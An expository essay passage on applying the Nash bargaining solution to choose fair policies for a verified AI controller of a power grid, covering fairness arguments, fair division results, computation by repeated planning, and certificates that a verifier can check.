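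A party can gain even more by splitting when the parties are dividing something that each uses alone. Two parties who value money equally would each get 50 out of 100. If one of them registered as two companies, each of the three parties would get a third, so its two companies would get 66.7 in total.

Fixed exponents can remove a party's incentive to split into several. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) uses the size of each group as its exponent. If the hospital represents 300 people and the factory 100, the rule chooses a lottery with a 62.5 percent chance of P and a 37.5 percent chance of Q. The expected gains are 8.5 for the hospital and about 2.1 for the factory. Registering the factory as two companies of 50 people each would not change the result, because their exponents would still add up to 100.

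Headcounts lead to new disputes, though. The hospital could claim to represent everyone in the city who might one day need it, including the factory's workers. Headcounts also give a patient on a ventilator the same weight as a visitor to the hospital café. And a large enough majority can push a small group almost down to its baseline, though never below it. Choosing the exponents is therefore a political decision, and it is better to make it openly than to let it depend on how the parties registered.

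### Those who cannot take part

Kolly and Segerie included future generations among the possible parties to davidad's bargain, but they didn't mention animals. Neither future generations nor animals can refuse an agreement or offer anything in return for one. If fairness is only mutual advantage among people who can bargain, nobody has a reason to include them, so the case for including them has to come from some other moral view.

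A trustee could represent them, but would have to supply everything the other parties supply for themselves. A fish can't say whether it prefers a guaranteed flow of cool river water to a lottery over two flows, so the trustee would have to estimate its utilities from biology and judgement. For future people, even the baseline is unclear, because the choice of policy can affect who is born. Someone who would never exist without the agreement has no ordinary baseline level of well-being to compare with their well-being under it.

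Choosing the trustee's weight is just as difficult. If the exponent reflected the number of people represented, everyone who will live near the grid over the next thousand years would far outnumber its present users, and their interests would largely determine the choice. An exponent of one would make all of them together count as much as the factory. With either exponent, the trustee could veto any policy that made its clients even slightly worse off.

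An unlimited future also brings Nash's symmetry and Pareto optimality axioms into conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with generations whose utilities are 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on forever. Swapping each odd generation with the next gives 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. Swapping each even generation with the next then gives 2, 2, 1, 2 and so on. Compared with the original sequence, the first generation is better off and nobody is worse off. By symmetry, the first and last sequences are equally good, since we only swapped people's places, but by Pareto optimality the last is better. A controller certified for ten years avoids this conflict only by ignoring everything after that.

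It seems easier to protect groups absent from the bargaining, such as fish and unborn people, through the safety specification. A limit on river temperature or long-lived waste doesn't require a utility function for them. The present parties would then bargain only over policies that stay within these limits. The limits prevent harm but give the absent groups no share of the benefits.

### Between the largest total and equal gains

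The case for the Nash rule's fairness begins with its position between two familiar ideals, maximising the total gain and maximising the gain of the worst-off party. Moore and colleagues describe a family of rules, due to the economist Hervé Moulin, with a parameter α for how strongly the rule penalises inequality. Setting α = 0 gives the first ideal, α = 1 gives the Nash rule, and letting α grow without limit gives the second ideal.

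On the grid, the rule chooses Q for every α from about 0.71 to 2.26, so a designer who wants somewhat more or less equality than the Nash product gives would still choose Q. That range depends on the units in which the parties report their utilities. Only the Nash product (α = 1) gives the same choice in all units, so a designer who wants a compromise between the two ideals but doesn't trust the units has a reason to prefer it.

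In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti gives a more precise argument. He agrees with Binmore that independence of irrelevant alternatives is not a compelling requirement for a fair arbitrator, and replaces it with a principle named after Patrick Suppes and Sen. Under this principle, an outcome is unfair if another feasible outcome would give both parties more, possibly after they swap places. Utilitarians and egalitarians can both accept this, because it only requires the arbitrator not to care who is who.

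Suppose an arbitrator chooses P, and it later turns out that one unit of the factory's utility is worth four of the hospital's. In common units, P gives the two parties gains of 10 and 4, while Q gives them 6 and 16. The choice of P was therefore unfair, because under Q the party that does better gets 16 instead of 10 and the party that does worse gets 6 instead of 4.

This can't happen to Q, because an outcome that gave both parties more after a swap would have a larger Nash product. Swapping two numbers doesn't change their product. Changing the units doesn't change which outcome has the largest product either. Mariotti proved that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that never violates the principle. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates it in one of his examples, where it gives gains of about 0.78 and 0.69. Another feasible outcome gives 0.725 and 0.8, and after a swap,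 that is more for both parties. The theorem doesn't need lotteries, so it also covers specifications that forbid them.

An arbitrator who follows the Nash rule therefore won't later find that the outcome violates Mariotti's principle when gains are measured in different units. But Mariotti applies the principle to gains above the baseline, so it doesn't address inequality in the baseline. The rich and the poor bargainer could both accept that the rule satisfies the principle and still disagree about whether the result is fair.

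The Nash rule also gives every party some gain whenever all of them can gain, which maximizing the sum doesn't guarantee. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, when the two rules led to different compromises and participants saw only numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum.

### Dividing goods

Research on fair division gives further reasons to favour maximising the product of utilities. Suppose several people share goods that they can split into any fractions, and each person's utility is the sum of the values of what they get. One attractive method gives everyone the same budget of imaginary money and finds prices at which people's favourite purchases use up all the goods. Nobody envies anyone else, because each person could have afforded anyone else's bundle. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum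 Nash Welfare*, note that this method produces exactly the allocations that maximise the product of utilities. In this setting, maximising the product achieves a kind of equality in resources as well as in utilities.

When goods can't be split, envy is sometimes unavoidable, as when two people want one painting. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximising the product of utilities still guarantees envy-freeness up to one good, which means that if I envy you, removing some single item from your bundle would end my envy. The allocation is also Pareto-optimal, and the two properties are hard to achieve together.

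They were partly responding to a complaint. One of four brothers who had to share more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture had emailed Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly. He had tested the site with three people and five equally valuable items, and it gave one person three items and the others one each. The old method allowed this because each person got at least what they could secure by dividing the items into three bundles and choosing last. If each item is worth 1, the Nash product is 3 for that allocation (3 × 1 × 1) and 4 for the more sensible split (2 × 2 × 1). Spliddit switched to the Nash product in May 2016.

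A recent theorem makes the result harder to dismiss as a coincidence. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) considers all rules that maximise some continuous, strictly increasing function of people's utilities. It proves that maximising the Nash product is the only such rule that guarantees that removing some fixed number of goods, however large, would end any envy.

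Suppose two people divide 100 identical items, each worth 1 to the first person and 4 to the second. Maximising the sum of the square roots of their utilities gives the first person 20 items and the second 80, so the first envies the second, and ending the envy would require removing 60 items from the larger share. With 1,000 items it would require removing 600, so no fixed number of removals is always enough. Maximising the Nash product splits the items equally in both cases.

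The proof also uses identical items. With enough of them, the fairness condition forces the rule to choose a nearly equal split over every other division. If utilities are scaled so that the equal split is worth 1 to each of n people, the alternatives are the points whose coordinates add up to n. These points also bounded the feasible set in Nash's proof. Celine and colleagues show that, as a result, multiplying one person's utility by any factor and dividing another's by the same factor can't affect the ranking, so only the product of the utilities matters.

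These theorems apply most directly to dividing goods such as hours of spare power or places on a waiting list. Choosing between P, Q and R is different, because one policy affects both parties and the hospital can't receive the factory's "bundle". Caragiannis and colleagues mention later work on such public decisions, in which the Nash product has attractive but weaker properties. The theorems also assume that everyone has an equal claim to the goods. People who think the hospital's needs should count for more would reject that assumption.

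### Fair because the parties would agree

Contractualism offers a different defence, holding that an arrangement is justified if the people it affects would agree to it under suitable conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose this as a standard for AI systems that serve people with different values. They argue that it avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others. In an ideal agreement, each person expects to do better than under their best outside option, and nobody has deceived, manipulated or coerced anyone.

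The Nash product is one suggested way to measure how good an agreement is. An AI system usually can't work out the ideal agreement, so it would choose between methods that use fewer resources, such as following an established rule or simulating a negotiation. It would pick the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the affected neighbours agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, a system that understands the ban as a rough substitute for their agreement can recognise an exception. The researchers also gave language models 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a common rule. In half of them, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models that simulated a bargain answered almost all the cases correctly, while models that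 only applied rules did much worse on that half. But the researchers had set the correct answers by the contractualist standard, so the test measures how well models can apply that standard, not whether it is fair.

Subtracting a cost from a Nash product also brings back the problem of units. Suppose a simulated negotiation would find Q, with a product of 24, and a simple rule would find P, with a product of 10. If the simulation's cost is 20 higher, the system should use the rule, because the product rises by only 14. But if the factory's utilities are multiplied by ten, which only changes their units, the products become 240 and 100, and the system should run the simulation. Using the logarithm of the product would avoid this, since a change of units would then add the same amount to both scores.

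Contractualism supports agreement in general, not the Nash product specifically. Levine and colleagues mention the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula as another way to define an ideal bargain, and they list rival standards, including principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A poor person might accept 23 out of 100 because the alternative is nothing, and still reasonably reject the rule that led to that offer. The ban on coercion helps only if it covers the pressure of poverty as well as deliberate threats.

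The defence would be stronger with real consent than with simulated consent. In davidad's design, the parties see the solver's choice before deployment and can vote it down. If the hospital and the factory both understand how the rule treats caution, headcounts and starting points, and still approve Q, each has much less ground for complaint. Patients, neighbours and future users who had no vote could still object.

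## Can the Nash solution be computed and certified?

A hospital that has to vote on the solver's choice will want to know that the policy is the Nash solution, but it can't compare every possible policy itself. If the controller may randomise and the world model is small enough, a planner can find the solution by solving a series of ordinary planning problems, and a verifier can check it by proving one inequality.

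### Why random mixtures help

Solvers usually maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is largest for the same policy as the product of the gains. A lottery between two policies gives each party the average of its two expected gains, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The sum is therefore concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a lower peak. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) notes that a standard method can then get as close to the Nash solution as desired in a reasonable time, if it has a fast way to test whether a combination of utilities is feasible.

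Many planners use a finite Markov decision process as their world model. It lists the states the system can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Let d(s, a) be the fraction of time the controller spends in state s taking action a. According to Alamdari and colleagues, none of these fractions can be negative, they must add up to 1, and the controller must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For example, if a battery is either full or empty, the controller must charge it as often as it discharges it.

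These conditions and each party's expected utility are all linear in d(s, a). *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) maximises the sum of the logarithms of such utilities under similar conditions. Dividing d(s, a) by the total time spent in s gives the probability with which the policy should take action a there.

Their formula omits the baseline, which in effect sets it to zero for every party. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that designers of such systems must specify a fallback for each party but usually leave it implicit. Subtracting the right baseline inside each logarithm is easy and keeps the problem concave.

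The number of states is a bigger obstacle. A grid with 50 switches, each on or off, has more than a quadrillion states, so a planner has to group similar states or give up on an exact answer.

### An algorithm that reuses an ordinary planner

Software for planning with a single objective can find the Nash solution if another program keeps changing the objective:

1. Start with any policy that gives every party a gain.
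2. Give each party a weight of 1 divided by its current gain.
3. Find the policy with the largest weighted sum of gains.
4. Mix that policy into the current one in the proportion that gives the largest Nash product, then return to step 2.

Suppose the search starts at R, where the hospital gains 1 and the factory 6. The weights are 1 and 1/6, so P scores 10.17, Q scores 6.67 and R scores 2. The planner picks P, and the best mixture of P and R has a 54 percent chance of P, which gives the hospital about 5.9 and the factory about 3.28. With the new weights, P and R both score 2 and Q scores 2.24. Mixing in Q helps both parties, so the search moves all the way to Q. The weights are then 1/6 and 1/4, and the search stops because no policy scores higher than Q.

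This is a version of the Frank-Wolfe method, from 1956. Zhao and Freund (2020), in *Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Method for Convex Composite Optimization*, prove a limit on the number of rounds it needs for objectives of this kind. For n parties, getting the highest score down to n(1 + e) takes at most about 24n/e rounds, plus a usually much smaller number that depends on the starting point. With two parties and a tolerance of 1 percent, the limit is roughly 4,850 rounds. Their proof uses a mixing rule with smaller steps, which would move only 5 percent of the way from R to P in the first round. The limit doesn't depend on the number of states, although the time each round takes does.

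For small models and the Nash rule, this method provides the reasonably quick search that ARIA's 2024 call for proposals asked for.

A designer can't skip the mixing by running the planner once, even with the right weights. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out that an ordinary planning problem with the Nash solution's weights can have several equally good answers. If Q fails verification, for instance, the solution is the lottery with gains of (5.9, 3.28). Its weights give P and R the same score, so the planner might return P or R alone instead of the lottery. The weights have to change from round to round, and the planner has to record the mixture.

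### Checking the answer

The score that stops the search also provides a certificate. Let the candidate policy give the parties gains of x₁, …, xₙ, all positive. It is the Nash solution exactly when every feasible policy, with gains y₁, …, yₙ, satisfies

y₁/x₁ + … + yₙ/xₙ ≤ n.

Suppose some policy violates this. If we mix a small probability t of it into the candidate, the sum of the logarithms of the gains initially rises at the rate y₁/x₁ + … + yₙ/xₙ − n, which is positive. The mixture has a larger Nash product, so the candidate wasn't the solution.

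Now suppose every policy satisfies the inequality. The average of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ is then at most 1. If a policy leaves nobody below the baseline, its ratios are not negative, so their geometric mean can't exceed their average. Their product is therefore also at most 1, and no such policy has a larger Nash product than the candidate. Nash's own proof used the same inequality in rescaled units.

Testing Q gives a sum of about 1.92 for P and 1.67 for R, both below 2. Lotteries need no separate test, because a lottery's sum is the average of the sums for the policies in it. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) states this test for choices among public goods and shows that passing it is equivalent to maximising the Nash product.

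The test also works for approximate solutions. If a verifier can prove that the sum never exceeds n(1 + e), the same argument shows that the best possible Nash product is at most (1 + e)ⁿ times the candidate's. After one round, the search reached a mixture with a product of about 19.3. The highest score there is 2.237, so e is about 0.119 and no policy can have a product above 24.2 (the true maximum is 24). A planner that had to stop after one round could therefore tell the parties how far below the maximum its product might be.

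With 100 parties and e at 1 percent, the best product could be 2.7 times the candidate's, but the geometric mean of the gains is still within 1 percent of the best, as *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions* (2022) notes for the general case. Each party's shortfall is also limited, because no policy that leaves the others at or above their baselines could give it more than n(1 + e) times its gain under the candidate.

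Even so, a small tolerance leaves some room for bias. With two parties and e at 1 percent, one party's gain can be almost 10 percent below its gain in the exact Nash solution, if the edge of the feasible set is nearly straight around that solution. A planner that favoured the hospital could use this slack every time and still pass the check. Designers should account for this when setting the tolerance, or require the planner to continue until further rounds stop changing the gains.

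### What the verifier has to prove

The verifier needs a lower bound on each party's gain from the candidate policy, which requires studying only that policy. It also needs an upper bound on the weighted sum of gains across all policies. This sum is a single objective, however many parties there are.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for such bounds in finite models. A certificate assigns a number to each state. For every action available in a state, the checker adds the immediate reward to the probability-weighted average of the next states' numbers, and confirms that the total is no larger than the state's own number. If this holds in every state, no policy has an expected total reward from a state above that state's number. A second set of numbers deals with runs that might never end.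 The theory doesn't allow negative rewards, but for runs of fixed length a designer can add a constant to the reward at every step and later subtract the total added from the bound.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved their checker correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also added certificates to Storm, a widely used program for analysing such models, and checking the certificates exposed bugs in their new code. This suits guaranteed-safe AI well because nobody has to trust the planner. An AI system could propose both the policy and the certificate, and a short program that people have verified could accept or reject them.

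Unsafe policies complicate the proof. Suppose P, Q and R all carry the maximum permitted risk of one in a million, and an unsafe policy with gains of (9, 4) carries a risk of three in a million. Its sum at Q is 2.5, so a bound covering all policies would fail even though Q is the best safe policy. To fix this, the verifier can subtract 0.25 from a policy's sum for each one in a million of risk above the limit, and add 0.25 for each one in a million below it. The unsafe policy's sum then falls to 2, and the other three sums stay the same. The adjustment never lowers a safe policy's sum, so an upper bound on the adjusted sums also holds for the original sums of the safe policies.

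Other tools can check several requirements together. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) presents certificates for combinations of similar conditions, such as limits on the probabilities of several different failures, or minimum levels for several long-run average rewards. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to conditions on infinite sequences of events, for example that every outage is eventually repaired.

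For large systems, the policy will probably be a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, and the Nash product is not a concave function of those parameters, so training can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The results can still be useful. In one test in *FairDICE*, an agent learned from 300 random walks through four rooms with three goals, each representing a different objective. The policy trained for the Nash product earned about 5 percent less in total than the one trained for the sum, but it scored 0.996 rather than 0.5 on an index of equality where 1 is perfect.

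The certificate doesn't depend on how anyone found the policy, so it can cover a neural network too. A verifier might prove the upper bound in a simplified world model where every policy does at least as well as in the full one. If the bound were 2.4 for two parties, the best product could be at most 44 percent higher than the network's. If the verifier can't prove a useful bound, it can still compare the network with a list of known alternatives. If the network passes, the parties know that no lottery over the list is better, but a policy outside the list still could be.

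### When averages are not enough

The easy case depends on lotteries. Suppose the controller must permanently assign each of 50 power lines to either the hospital or the factory. There are again more than a quadrillion possible assignments, and a mixture of two assignments isn't itself an assignment. If both parties value the lines identically, the largest product comes from splitting the total value as equally as possible. This is a classic problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Letting the controller switch lines between the parties from hour to hour would make the problem easy again.

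The same difficulty arises if designers want every actual outcome to be balanced, not just the expected gains. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two objectives. A coin toss between two actions produces expected returns with a product of 25, but the product of the actual returns is 9 whichever action the coin selects. A third action gives a product of 16 for certain. A planner therefore chooses the coin toss if it maximizes the product of expected returns, and the third action if it maximizes the product of actual returns.

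In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) prefer to judge a policy by its actual returns rather than its expected returns, because a policy can look fair in expectation even if every run leaves some user with nothing. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy by this standard. Their proof turns the division of indivisible items into a planning problem, where the controller sees one item at a time and chooses which user gets it. The environment is deterministic, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty. The version with expected returns can be solved efficiently.

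A policy for actual returns also has to remember what each party has already received. Fan and colleagues compare this to a household assistant choosing a dessert, which should consider whose favourite it bought last week. Including these running totals in each state makes the model much larger. If each total can take 1,000 values, the number of states grows by a factor of a million with two parties and 10³⁰ with ten. A certificate of the kind Chatterjee and colleagues use has a number for every state, so it grows by the same factor.

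Nash's theory uses expected utilities, which already include each party's attitude to risk. It doesn't require taking the logarithm of actual utilities, which would count that attitude twice. Designers who worry about one-sided outcomes can limit them in the safety specification without changing the Nash product.

A different problem arises when every option is a loss. Cookson and colleagues mention power companies that must decide which neighbourhoods to cut off during a shortage. If the baseline is uninterrupted power, no policy produces a gain. Minimising the product of the losses would be a serious mistake, because the product is zero when one neighbourhood takes all the cuts. Measuring gains relative to an uncontrolled blackout avoids this problem, but then the choice of baseline affects how the neighbourhoods share the cuts.

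### Small gains magnify errors

An error of 0.1 in the factory's gain changes the Nash product at Q by 2.5 percent. If the factory's gain were only 0.1, the same error could double the product or reduce it to zero. The certificate has the same weakness, because a party with a gain of 0.1 gets a weight of 10, which multiplies any error in its utilities by 10.

Errors that are proportional to the gains do less harm. If every stated gain is within 5 percent of the true one, each ratio in the certificate is off by at most about 10.5 percent. For two parties, the best policy's true product is then at most about 22 percent higher than that of a policy that passes the test exactly. Measuring utilities to within a few percent is therefore good enough unless a party is close to the baseline.

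Small gains also slow down learning. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies a system that repeatedly picks from a list of actions and observes only how the chosen action turned out for each party. It measures how far the geometric mean of the parties' expected utilities falls short of the best possible. With N parties, the average shortfall after T rounds shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/N), and no algorithm can do better in general. Halving the shortfall takes 4 times as many rounds with two parties and 1,024 times as many with ten.

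The plain product seems easier, since 4 times as many rounds are enough for any number of parties. But if ten parties each have a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the product is about 0.001, so a tiny error in it can hide a large loss for someone. Zhang and colleagues show that if the utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round, the average shortfall may not shrink. It shrinks if the system can see afterwards what every action would have given each party. A good world model could provide that information without anyone having to try bad policies in a real hospital.

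### Several world models

If the solver uses each party's worst-case gain over several world models, the problem is still concave for lotteries over a list of policies. In each model, a party's gain from a lottery is the average of its gains from the policies, weighted by their probabilities. The smallest of these averages is a concave function of the probabilities, and so is its logarithm.

Suppose policy A gives the hospital 8 in a harsh winter and 2 in a mild one, policy B does the reverse, and both always give the factory 4. The hospital's worst case is 2 under either policy, but 5 under an even lottery between them. To certify the lottery, the verifier can use the hospital's average gain over the two models, because its worst case can't exceed that average. Both policies then score 5/5 + 4/4 = 2, so the lottery passes. With only the harsh-winter model, A would score 2.6 and the lottery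 would fail, so the certificate must also include suitable weights for the models.

Planning over all possible policies is harder. A controller spends its time in different states in different winters, so each model needs its own set of fractions d(s, a). All the sets must come from the same policy, and that condition isn't linear. The difficulty disappears if the models differ only in their rewards, not in how the grid behaves. Otherwise, the verifier can prove a looser bound by allowing for a hypothetical competitor that knows which model is right. Here that competitor would use A in harsh winters and B in mild ones and score 2.6, so the verifier couldn't rule out a product 69 percent higher.

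### How many questions the parties must answer

All these calculations start from the parties' utilities, which somebody has to find out. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, ask how much one can learn from parties who only accept or reject proposals. They have AI deployments in mind, where safety reviewers, regulators and affected groups may each insist on a minimum standard. (Goldberg belongs to Brill's ARIA-funded team.)

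In one of their examples, three parties judge three options, and each option fails at least one party's standard. A lottery that chooses the options with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 percent satisfies all three parties. Their basic procedure searches for such a lottery by proposing one and checking whether each party accepts it. If a party refuses, the procedure determines exactly which lotteries that party would accept, then proposes a new one that meets all the requirements found so far. If no lottery can satisfy everyone, the procedure proves it, so the designers know to look for better options rather than another compromise among the existing ones.

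The procedure finds a party's limits by varying the odds between an option the party accepts and one it rejects until the party's answer changes. Locating each such turning point to within a thousandth takes about ten questions. The total number of questions grows in proportion to the number of options and to the number of digits of precision. Every party has to answer some questions, but when there are far more parties than options, a randomised version needs to find the full limits of only a small share of the parties.

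A lottery that everyone accepts need not be the Nash solution. On the grid, the hospital and the factory would both accept P, and the procedure could stop there. But the turning points, the probabilities at which each party switches from rejecting a lottery to accepting it, give enough information to apply the Nash rule. Suppose one option is a planned outage that would leave the hospital 6 units below its baseline. The hospital would accept a lottery between P and the outage if the chance of P were at least 37.5 percent. The minimum is 50 percent for Q and about 86 percent for R. The hospital's gains from P, Q and R are therefore in the ratio 10 to 6 to 1. These ratios are sufficient because the Nash rule doesn't depend on the scale of each party's gains.

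Three policies require only thirty yes-or-no questions per party. With thousands of policies, an interviewer would have to ask about features such as reserve capacity and interruptions, and assume that utilities depend on them in a simple way. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) instead pursues the Nash objective in systems that learn from users' comparisons between two options.

### False answers

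Choo and colleagues assume that the answers are correct. But a party that expects the solver to use the Nash rule may have reason to lie. Suppose each party can either tell the truth or claim that only its favourite policy is better than no deal. The table shows the true gains that result.

| | Factory tells the truth | Factory lies |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tells the truth | 6, 4 | 5, 3.78 |
| Hospital lies | 6.4, 3 | 5.5, 3.5 |

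The hospital does better by lying, whatever the factory does. The factory does better by telling the truth if the hospital is honest, but by lying if the hospital lies. So both lie, the solver tosses a coin between P and R, and both end up worse off than if they had both been honest.

A more extreme lie can benefit the liar even more. If the factory claims that P and Q would leave it far below its baseline, the solver will choose R, the factory's favourite, which raises the factory's gain from 4 to 6 and lowers the hospital's from 6 to 1. If the hospital, to get P, makes the same claim about Q and R, the solver finds no lottery acceptable to both, and both are left with the baseline.

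If a party lied about its preferences, the verifier would still produce a valid proof that the policy is the Nash solution for the preferences reported. Software that estimates utilities from meter readings or past purchases would make lying harder, but a party that knows about the software can change its behaviour in advance. Institutions that publish their reasons and deal with each other for years also have more to lose if a lie is discovered. None of this guarantees honesty, so designers should treat reported utilities as evidence to examine rather than as facts.

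### What the rival rules would cost

In finite models where lotteries are allowed, none of the four main rules is prohibitively expensive.

| Rule | How to find the policy | Upper bounds the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | One ordinary planning problem | 1 |
| Egalitarian solution | One linear programme | 1 |
| Nash product | A series of ordinary planning problems | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | Each party's largest gain, then one linear programme | n + 1 |

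A linear programme maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. It can find the egalitarian solution by making the smallest gain as large as possible, and the verifier again needs suitable weights to check the result. On the grid, weights of 2/7 on the hospital's gain and 5/7 on the factory's show that no policy can give both parties gains above about 4.57.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so certifying it requires extra bounds on those gains. With 100 parties, the verifier would have to prove 101 upper bounds instead of one, and an error in any party's maximum would change what counts as an equal fraction for everyone.

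The Nash product compares worst with other rules when learning is by trial and error. According to *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the losses incurred while learning to maximise it can grow exponentially with the number of parties, partly because the product itself can grow that fast. For the rule that helps the worst-off party, the corresponding lower limit on losses is the same as for a single party.

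Some voting rules are even harder to compute. Alamdari and colleagues adapted several to choose among all possible policies, including one in which each party approves a certain share of them. They proved that some of these rules are computationally hard and had to use mixed-integer programmes, which combine linear conditions with yes-or-no choices and can take a very long time to solve. The rules use only each party's ranking of the policies, but they still depend on how the parties compare lotteries, because the policies can randomise and each party ranks them by expected reward.
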